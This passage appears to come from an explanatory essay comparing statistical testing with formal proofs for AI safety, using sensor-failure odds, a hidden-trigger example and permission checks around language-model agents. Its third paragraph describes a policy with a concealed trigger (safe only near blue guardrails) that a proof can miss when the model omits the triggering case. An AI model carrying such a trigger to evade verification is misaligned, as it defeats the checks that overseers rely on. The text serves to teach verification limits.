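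If the sensor freezes only once in 100,000 rollouts, 97% of such tests will miss it, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound on p of only 0.1%. The proof can help here because it reduces the question of safety to a question about sensors and wheels. The manufacturer may have records from millions of hours of the same sensor's use in other machines. Those records remain useful after the developer retrains the policy, as long as the new policy doesn't put the sensor under different conditions, but the developer would have to run the rollouts again with the new policy.

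A statistical bound from trials on the real system is usually better evidence than a proof when nobody can model the environment accurately and the acceptable failure rate is high enough to test, as with many robots that work around people. A proof is better when the rules are known exactly, as in a board game or conventional software, and failures must be extremely rare or someone may deliberately choose the worst starting state.

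A proof can also rule out a hidden trigger, but only if the model includes the trigger. For example, the policy that crosses lava safely only when it sees blue guardrails can't be validly proved safe in a model that contains bridges without guardrails, and a model checker would return a failing trace. But if every bridge in the model has guardrails, the proof could succeed even though the policy would still fail in use on bridges without them.

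Nobody has an accurate model of the web or of everything users may ask, so we can't yet prove how a general language-model agent will behave in all cases. A developer can still prove properties of the conventional software around it, for example that a permission check blocks every delete command outside one folder. That proof would hold whatever the language model had learned.
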